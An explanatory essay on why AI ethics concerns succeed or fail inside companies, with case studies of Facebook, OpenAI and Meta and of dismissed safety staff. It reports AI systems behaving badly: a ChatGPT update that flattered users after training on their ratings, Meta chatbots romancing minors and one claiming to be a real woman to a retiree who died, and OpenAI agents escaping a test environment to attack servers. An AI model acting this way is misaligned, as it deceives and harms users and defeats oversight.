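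Product managers do not necessarily think they decide whether an ethics concern changes a product. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Engineers and ethicists in earlier studies had described product managers as gatekeepers who could let an ethical concern through or stop it. The product managers saw themselves more as "guardrails". They kept to the standards senior managers had set and left the harder ethical questions to those managers or to specialists.

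Sometimes none of these groups takes responsibility for a concern. A product manager who worked with generative AI described the many teams and approvals a product went through before release, and said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". An engineer can leave a concern to the product manager, who assumes that the ethics team has dealt with it, while the ethics team has no authority to act. The concern can go unresolved even if each of them behaves reasonably. The researchers found this trust in colleagues' approval mainly at larger companies with more specialised teams, which are also the most likely to have an ethics team.

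Pay and promotion add to the problem. One interviewee said that promotions at their company were "very tied to shipping stuff", so a product manager who delayed a release to check it could hurt their own career. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

The survey also covered eight practices, from protecting private data to adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its faults. About 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data, but only 14% had done adversarial testing. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a respondent had adopted a given practice were roughly two to four times as high. Clear incentives were associated with higher odds of audits and tests for bias, but had no significant link to protecting data or documenting how a system worked. This fits the idea that one person can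 take small precautions alone but needs the company's support for anything that requires a team and a budget.

These are correlations, and taking ethics seriously may well lead a company to have both committed leaders and more testing. The respondents reported their own behaviour, and only about half described their role as product manager. Google funded the research.

It is even harder to tell who is responsible when several teams build parts of the same product. A manager at the company studied by Moharana and colleagues described how a hardware team and a software team passed an accessibility problem back and forth "like a hot potato". A data scientist there worked on an application for outside customers that used another team's generative model. If the model's pictures misrepresented a group of people, it was unclear whether the application team, the model team or the customer should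 correct them. The reviewers could flag accessibility problems but had no clear rule for deciding which ones should block a launch, and one safety analyst went by whether a fault looked "extra bad".

Companies that buy AI from one another face the same confusion on a larger scale. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how a supplier's update to a model can introduce errors into a customer's product without the customer knowing or being able to undo it. The customer can then blame the model, while the supplier can blame how the customer used it. The customer's ethics team might identify the harm correctly but have nobody in the company who can fix the cause.

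### The cost of persisting

Ethics staff who can't require changes depend on colleagues who trust them, and technology companies' frequent reorganisations can break up those relationships. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried, though knowing might have avoided repeating their work. Each time a sympathetic manager moves, ethics staff have to explain the problem again to a new manager who may have different priorities.

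People interviewed more recently by Moharana and colleagues made the same complaint. One manager had found an accessibility expert who could help with a product, then lost the contact after a reorganisation and layoffs. A safety analyst, asked whom they would consult about accessibility, said they could have given a better answer a year earlier. A product manager with more than ten years at the company remembered central experts who held office hours, and believed that tools and templates had since replaced them. Templates can help with familiar problems, but it takes a person to argue with a product team about an unfamiliar one.

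Speaking up can also hurt a person's career. Companies evaluate people on their launches and metrics, and a person who delays a launch may damage their own results and those of colleagues they will need later. One former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was "a risky thing to do". Another had started the ethics work at his company and left because he expected that he would one day find a serious fault shortly before a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he knew of no protection for doing so.

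Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to see the work as a calling. One woman of colour described having to stay diplomatic when colleagues' attacks on her work went beyond ordinary criticism. The interviews are better evidence of fear than of punishment, since the researchers did not check how companies had treated people who objected. But fear alone can stop someone from raising a concern, and then there is no record of the company refusing to act on it.

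### What persuades a product team

Ethics staff sometimes persuade a company to change a product. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that worked: the law requires the change, the change improves the product, or the company is in a crisis.

Legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, this overrides "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Privacy and civil rights law had led some companies to create teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer. Ethics staff also warned product teams about expensive lawsuits, and could do so before a law took effect because companies prepared for rules they expected.

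Some ethics staff avoid the word "ethics" and argue for changes on the grounds of product quality. A doctoral student who had worked in ethics roles at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely mentioned fairness to engineers and offered instead to help them make a better product. Improving a product often makes it less harmful too, since a chatbot that invents facts or insults people is both bad and harmful. Some staff use this language as a tactic, while others sincerely believe that an ethical product is one that works well for every user.

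A crisis gives ethics staff more power for a while. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, product teams worry more about what could go wrong, and Ahlawat and colleagues heard from staff who could then change a model with much less negotiation. Some effects can outlast the crisis. One engineer's method for telling different kinds of sensitive content apart during high-risk periods grew into a broader project.

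A concern that fits none of these arguments is unlikely to change the product. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start work on a problem if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results.

Product teams usually value an improvement by the number of users it reaches, so harms to small groups are easily left out. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life on a social platform, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main goals. Several participants also said that their teams had shifted towards legal compliance and had little time left to help users understand or control the systems they used.

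A product team may also accept the concern but choose a fix that protects the company more than the user. To avoid offensive answers, it can block any output that mentions certain identities, which lowers the risk of a scandal but also removes people with those identities from the product's answers. At one social media company, executives wanted to show less civic and political content of every kind to make the platform more entertaining. An integrity team had to point out that some of it was valuable to society.

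Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. The company does little ethics work beyond what the law, its customers or a crisis requires.

Their findings support the critics who say that ethics work succeeds only where it suits the business or the law requires it. They give less support to critics who say it changes nothing, since participants described models they had altered and launches they had influenced. There were also exceptions to the pattern at several companies, where executives who cared about ethics backed mitigations that product leaders opposed. But ethics staff often narrowed their requests before making them because they knew what a product team would refuse, so a company that counted only the requests it had accepted would overestimate its ethics team's influence.

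### More staff and reviews, but still a low priority

Many of these interviews date from 2022 and 2023, and companies have built up their ethics work since. Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review gives the broadest account of the change, covering studies published between 2019 and August 2025.

Developers have become more aware of ethical issues. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Later studies found developers who could explain why these things mattered even when they had no formal responsibility for them. One researcher's interviews with the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 also indicated a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

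The work has also become more organised. Developers in the early studies often tested for bias only after a public incident, or because one colleague cared about it. Since 2023, more developers have described regular procedures for fairness testing, and some teams consider possible bias while still defining the problem a model should solve. Companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some have set up committees to oversee the work or added good documentation to employees' performance targets. These changes address several weaknesses the ethics workers described, especially late involvement and dependence on personal favours.

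More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. These companies have too few ethics staff, and product teams set the timetables and budgets for their work. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said they only had time for superficial bias tests. Start-ups have even less capacity for this work than large companies. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that responsible AI is now formally part of many people's jobs, but those who argue for it still meet resistance from leaders.

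The figure of 120 counts studies, not companies, and covers the whole period, so it does not show that three-quarters of companies neglect ethics today. Researchers in this field also tend to ask people what obstacles they face, and most people can name some. The recent studies are better evidence that the problem persists, because they still report it after the new roles and reviews have appeared.

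The review has other gaps. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and most participants came from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. (The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another.) Few of the studies deal specifically with generative AI, and the reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different. The review includes nothing published after August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but also have some stake in how it is seen. Their criticism of companies is extensive, though, so any bias towards the industry cannot have been very strong.

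The largest limitation is that 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how a concern gets lost. When people in different jobs at different companies independently describe late consultation and fixed launch dates, it is hard to dismiss their accounts as the complaints of a few disappointed employees. But interviewees are not a random sample. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may overrepresent people with a grievance, who may be keener to talk, and miss people with the most serious stories, who may be the least free to do so.

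Interviewees also see only part of what happens. Many of the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues could describe their measurements in detail but said they knew little about how product teams had used them. A product team might have rejected a recommendation for a good reason that nobody passed on, or quietly adopted it in the next version. An outsider who hears only the ethics team's account can seldom judge whether the concern was justified. Even fairly precise figures can be hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out, but that figure would include an auditor whose clients ignored only one recommendation out of fifty.

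Estimating how often concerns fail would require records of decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies with a bias metric on their A/B testing platform count how often they approve a change that exceeds the acceptable level. A company that logs its tests and launches could probably calculate this without interviewing anyone. To learn whether the approved changes hurt people, it would also have to track what happened to users after release.

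## What happens when a warning conflicts with growth figures?

Leaked documents, a lawsuit and one company's own post-mortem have revealed three decisions in which a warning conflicted with a company's push for growth. In 2020 Facebook weakened a change that would have shown people fewer of the posts they considered harmful. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that its own testers had doubts about. Meta, Facebook's parent company, approved rules that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

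### Facebook: posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world, which alarmed some employees. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), described how the company's engineers and data scientists responded. They trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then had the news feed rank those posts lower so that fewer people would see them.

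In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls these visits "sessions", and its executives watch the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote on the company's internal network, and said this had motivated it to try something else. In a second experiment, the model demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the early tests, and neither sessions nor time spent fell.

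The company approved the second version. Nobody has said publicly who approved it, or whether any manager rejected the first. Going by the summary, the team seems to have changed its own design after seeing the sessions figure, so there may have been no rejection. Sessions worked much like a guardrail metric in an ordinary A/B test, because the team could reduce harm as far as it liked provided that people kept opening the app.

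Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that no change to the news feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and said the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. Neither statement contradicts the account of the experiment, which is based on a written summary that the reporters had seen. A fall in sessions can also be the deciding factor when other factors were considered.

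Facebook may have had better reasons for caution than the summary gives. A user might call a post bad for the world because it reports a massacre, and hiding such news would not obviously improve the feed. The weaker version still demoted some posts, so the staff did change the product. It is impossible to judge how much they gave up without knowing how far sessions fell and how many more objectionable posts the weaker version left in place, and neither figure is public.

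The trade-off was probably real. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises an experiment in which researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Those people saw substantially less content from untrustworthy sources, but also clicked and reacted less.

In the same month, Facebook made a stronger change without knowing how it would affect usage. A few days after the US presidential election, employees showed the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the calmer feed, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said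 the company had never planned to make it permanent. Ethics staff elsewhere have similarly told interviewers that they gain influence in a crisis and lose it afterwards.

Staff also faced obstacles other than growth. They had proposed telling users when they had interacted with false news and directing them to a fact-check. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed this because the notices would have gone disproportionately to people who shared false stories from right-wing sites. Rosen disputed this account and said the tool had worked less well than hoped.

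### OpenAI: an update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the choice from the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The leading candidate, known internally as HH, went before release to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

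OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weaker warning. Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never included it in the formal review. It is unclear from these accounts how well the decision-makers understood what was wrong.

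The test results supported releasing HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees, and the return rate had become an important measure of success. HH had also done well on tests of intelligence and safety, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

An A/B test of this kind was poorly suited to finding the fault, because OpenAI judged it partly by the same sort of user rating it had used to train the model. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and adjusts towards the kind of answer that scores well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the new score helped to weaken the influence of the main score, which had kept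 flattery in check. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the A/B test.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It says it launched the update because users had liked the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The company does not say who made that decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update but may not have had the final say.

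The decision was easier to criticise afterwards than to get right at the time. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, the company had to check hundreds of signals before a release, and almost all of them looked fine. Models under development often behave oddly, and testers can struggle to tell what is wrong or whether they are imagining it.

OpenAI released the HH update to all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints about its absurd flattery began at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday. It restored a version from March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last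 couple of" updates were too flattering.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, much less time than the March version, so it is unlikely to account for many of these cases.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let faults in a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

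Later reporting covers the product well but includes little about the launch process. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements don't show that a tester's unease can now stop a release, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no case in which it has.

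The pressure to grow continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Meta: rules that allowed romance with children

In August 2025 Reuters described a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". This internal document set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the report.

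Some employees had objected to romantic chatbots long before this. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions that posed as minors, and the head of global safety agreed. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that teenagers could end up using the companions mainly for sexual conversation. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), staff in several departments feared that the rush to popularise the chatbots had crossed ethical lines.

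No test results or usage figures from this decision are public, so the evidence for growth's role comes from employees' accounts. Employees who spoke to Horwitz for *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025) said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them recalled meetings in 2024 at which Zuckerberg scolded managers for introducing the companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on those meetings.

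According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. There is no sign that anyone overruled the chief ethicist, whereas critics usually describe ethics staff who learn of a decision too late or lose the argument.

In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" to switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". Mark Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with the safety staff on some other points. According to a message from February 2024, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using characters under 18 for romance.

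Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of picking documents selectively. In posts quoted in Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), he also said the February message contradicted Reuters' headline that Zuckerberg had blocked limits on "sex-talking chatbots for minors". He has a point about explicit conversations, but his reply does not address the parental controls or romantic talk that stopped short of being explicit. The case against Zuckerberg is also second-hand, since the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote.

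Meta released the companions in early 2024, and users as young as 13 could talk to its chatbots. The *Journal* tested the chatbots in 2025 and found that they would join in sexual conversations with underage users. Meta called the tests "manufactured" (Fortune, 2025) but did not deny the results.

When Reuters asked about the rules that August, Meta deleted the passages on romance with children, which Stone called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The company kept rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Horwitz reports that a 76-year-old man, confused since a stroke, died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. The rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting meetings, and Meta's chatbots were still doing both four months after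 his death.

The day after the Reuters report, a US senator wrote to Zuckerberg demanding that Meta preserve its records for an investigation (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). In October, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). Employees had recorded the rejection of parental controls 19 months earlier. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico case was due to go to trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version.

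### What went wrong in each case

A lack of information explains little about what happened at Facebook, where the team had measured both the harm and the downside of reducing it. It explains even less at Meta, whose written rules spelled out the conduct. The explanation fits OpenAI best, because the company had no release test for sycophancy. But a researcher had identified the risk in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published principles also told its models to avoid sycophancy, so this was also a case of policy decoupled from practice.

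The choice of metric did more damage. Sessions and daily return rates count a visit whether it helps or harms the user, so a company that judges a model by them will count its most dependent users as successes. OpenAI had reason to worry about this before the update. In a month-long study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use hurt anyone, because lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.

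A better metric might have caught HH, but Facebook already had a measure of harm and still chose the version that protected sessions. Companies have to decide how much growth a reduction in harm is worth, and they seldom write the answer down. Meta came close to doing so for fraudulent advertising. According to a February 2025 document described in another Reuters report, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures costing more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million over six months. "We have specific revenue guardrails", the team's manager wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

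Lack of authority mattered in all three companies, though in different ways. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and the testers who disliked HH could only advise. A veto might have stopped the update if they had been sure enough to use it. A veto would not have helped the staff at Facebook or those at Meta who wanted parental controls, because they were trying to add something to a product. They needed the power to make a product team build it and accept the drawbacks.

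Meta's rules on romance with children are the clearest case of poor ethical judgement. Any ethics team could reject them without running an experiment. If the passages were an error, as Stone said, then reviewers from three departments missed them or failed to object. Markey, another US senator, called their inclusion "inexplicable" and urged Meta to stop minors from using AI chatbots on its platforms.

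It is harder to say how much blame the chief ethicist deserves. That person may have approved all or only part of the document, and may have objected to the passages before signing. The reviewers' instructions could also matter. The document says its standards do not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so the reviewers may have been looking for the worst answer the company could defend. An ethicist who accepts that task can take part in every meeting and still approve something almost anyone outside the company would reject.

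## What happened to ethics staff and promises that stood in the way of business plans?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all dismissed ethics staff or broken up their teams, and Google and Anthropic have withdrawn promises that limited what they could build. Critics cite these events as proof that companies tolerate ethics work only until it becomes inconvenient. The companies usually give another reason, such as a breach of policy, a reorganisation or competition from less careful rivals. Outsiders can seldom establish the facts of a dismissal because the company holds most of the records. Rewritten promises are easier to judge because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

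### Google's council and its ethics researchers

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss topics including facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. They accused Google of valuing closeness to power above the wellbeing of both groups. Google said it had wanted a range of views. One of the other members resigned, and on 4 April Google cancelled the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

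The cancellation is weak evidence that Google resists ethical advice, because the council never met and so cannot have obstructed a product, and the employees who got it cancelled believed they were defending ethics. It better shows how insecure an outside board is, since Google could end this one after nine days without anyone's consent.

The dispute over Timnit Gebru concerned a paper she wrote in 2020, when she and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues wrote it with her. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* examined large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. It warned that training these models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could check so much text for bias, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google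 already used such a model in its search engine.

In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked to know who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google refused this and some other conditions. She also emailed an internal mailing list, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. On 2 December Google refused her conditions and said it accepted her resignation. It ended her employment immediately, saying that parts of her email to the list were not what it expected of a manager.

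Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told staff that she had resigned. They agree on most of the sequence of events. "Fired" seems the better word, since Gebru had offered to discuss a leaving date and Google chose one without her.

They also disagree about the paper. Dean said it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that internal reviewers received it a day before the deadline, when they needed two weeks. But authors can usually fix such an omission by adding a few references, and another Google researcher said that reviewers had only ever checked his papers for sensitive material. Reuters reported the same month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had asked that at least three papers not present its technology in a negative light.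 This makes Dean's explanation look incomplete, though it doesn't prove that Google wanted to suppress the findings. The paper passed the conference's own review and came out in March 2021.

Mitchell kept criticising Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Collecting evidence against an employer from its own systems may well break its data rules, however good the evidence is. Google could therefore have had a genuine reason to dismiss Mitchell and also have been glad to lose a critic.

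Google continued this kind of research. Dean apologised for the way the company had handled Gebru's exit, and Google put Marian Croak, an experienced engineering executive, in charge of a broader responsible AI group. In May 2021 Croak said the number of researchers would double to 200. The size of the staff doesn't show whether researchers were free to criticise an important product, which was the point in dispute.

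### Microsoft's ethics and society team

At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team helped product teams apply them to particular designs. At its largest, in 2020, the ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. They ran exercises in which designers imagined how a planned product might hurt people. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company, which left about seven people. It laid off the rest in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

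Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported the closure using interviews with former employees and a recording of a meeting about the 2022 reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's most senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, and that the pressure was "very, very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably would not. He also said the work was "evolving", because Microsoft was moving more of it into the product teams.

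Montgomery's plan had some merit, since ethics staff inside product teams tend to hear of problems earlier. But they also report to managers whom the company judges on launches. Few large companies have room for a central team that helps everyone, and even fewer would close one while preparing their most important release in years if they thought its advice was essential to that work.

A dispute from the team's last months suggests what Microsoft may have lost. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, the team warned that users could copy the style of living artists and damage their livelihoods. It suggested blocking living artists' names or creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before it began testing the product in several countries.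 Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could have addressed those concerns in other ways.

Microsoft continued its ethics work after closing this team. In May 2023 the company counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time. A year later it counted more than 400, over half of them full time. The Office of Responsible AI continued to write rules and review sensitive uses, and its caseload has since become substantial.

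They may still be right about the work this team did. Reviewing a sensitive use is a different job from discussing with designers what could go wrong, so a rise in reviews doesn't mean that anyone took over those discussions. Former members said that product teams often read the office's principles without knowing how to apply them. Little was lost if product teams have since learned to apply them on their own, but otherwise the company could have more responsible AI staff than before and still find certain harms later than it used to.

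### Reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. In posts quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

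An opinion piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Other explanations are possible. A team that loses both leaders in a week is hard to keep together, and OpenAI said it would spread the work across its research groups. Sutskever also had another possible reason to leave, because he had led the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, the previous year. Another Fortune article (2024) noted that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear, though its writer found it hard to believe that the tone he set had nothing to do with them.

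The shortage of computing power is better evidence than the resignations. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" in its last months. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never came close to providing the promised share. OpenAI had not strictly broken its promise by May 2024, since it had three years left to deliver. But a team that depends on computing power can't run its experiments in the first year if that power might not arrive until the fourth. After OpenAI dissolved the team, outsiders had no obvious way to check whether the work still received the promised resources.

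Altman replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it. Later that month, OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had left by August. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who joined the rival company Anthropic, as Leike had.

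Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for such systems, resigned in October 2024 mainly because he wanted more freedom to publish, rather than in protest. But he also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. OpenAI broke up his team and moved its members elsewhere. Anthropic lost safety staff too. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both companies had publicly quit within a week.

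OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in the summer of 2026, merging it with research under a new vice-president. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July that he was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger might help safety staff influence a model while researchers are still building it. It might also make it harder for them to object, because the same executive now has to produce capable models and decide how much caution they need.

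Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left the following month. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) described her departure as one of several at a time of growing concern about safety. Her short stay doesn't show why she left, since people leave senior jobs within a year for many reasons.

A dispute then arose over whether another team, OpenAI's preparedness team, still existed. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reportedly described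 the change to the team as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. Its spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, included this reply alongside the original report and acknowledged that the company should have been asked for comment before the article was published. According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now look after separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change.

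Who assesses the combined risks matters more than whether these people still form a "team". The cybersecurity specialists and the biologists might each find a model acceptable, yet it could be dangerous because it can combine the two kinds of skill. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If Jain has the time and authority to put the separate assessments together and stop a release, the change may have done little harm, but the reporting lines alone don't show whether that is the case.

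### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they were involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and later called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

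The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, summarised in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

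These accounts are compatible up to a point, since researchers can break a legitimate rule by sharing information for the sake of safety. OpenAI also has good reason to protect some of what its safety staff know, because details of a weakness can help an attacker. The important fact is what the three disclosed, which OpenAI has not revealed. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes a post on this point by Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July. He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a severe step was justified.

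An independent person could compare the documents with the policy without publishing either. Until someone does, neither the vague phrase "breach of trust" nor the researchers' confidence in their own motives shows whether the dismissals were fair.

The researchers' complaint about the effect on colleagues is easier to assess. They feared that the dismissals, and what OpenAI had said about them, would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the company acted in good faith. Korbak was in contact with outside investigators as part of his work, and anyone else whose job requires this now knows that a misjudgement could get them fired. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would help. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company. Staff would then also rely less on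 their own judgement about what to share.

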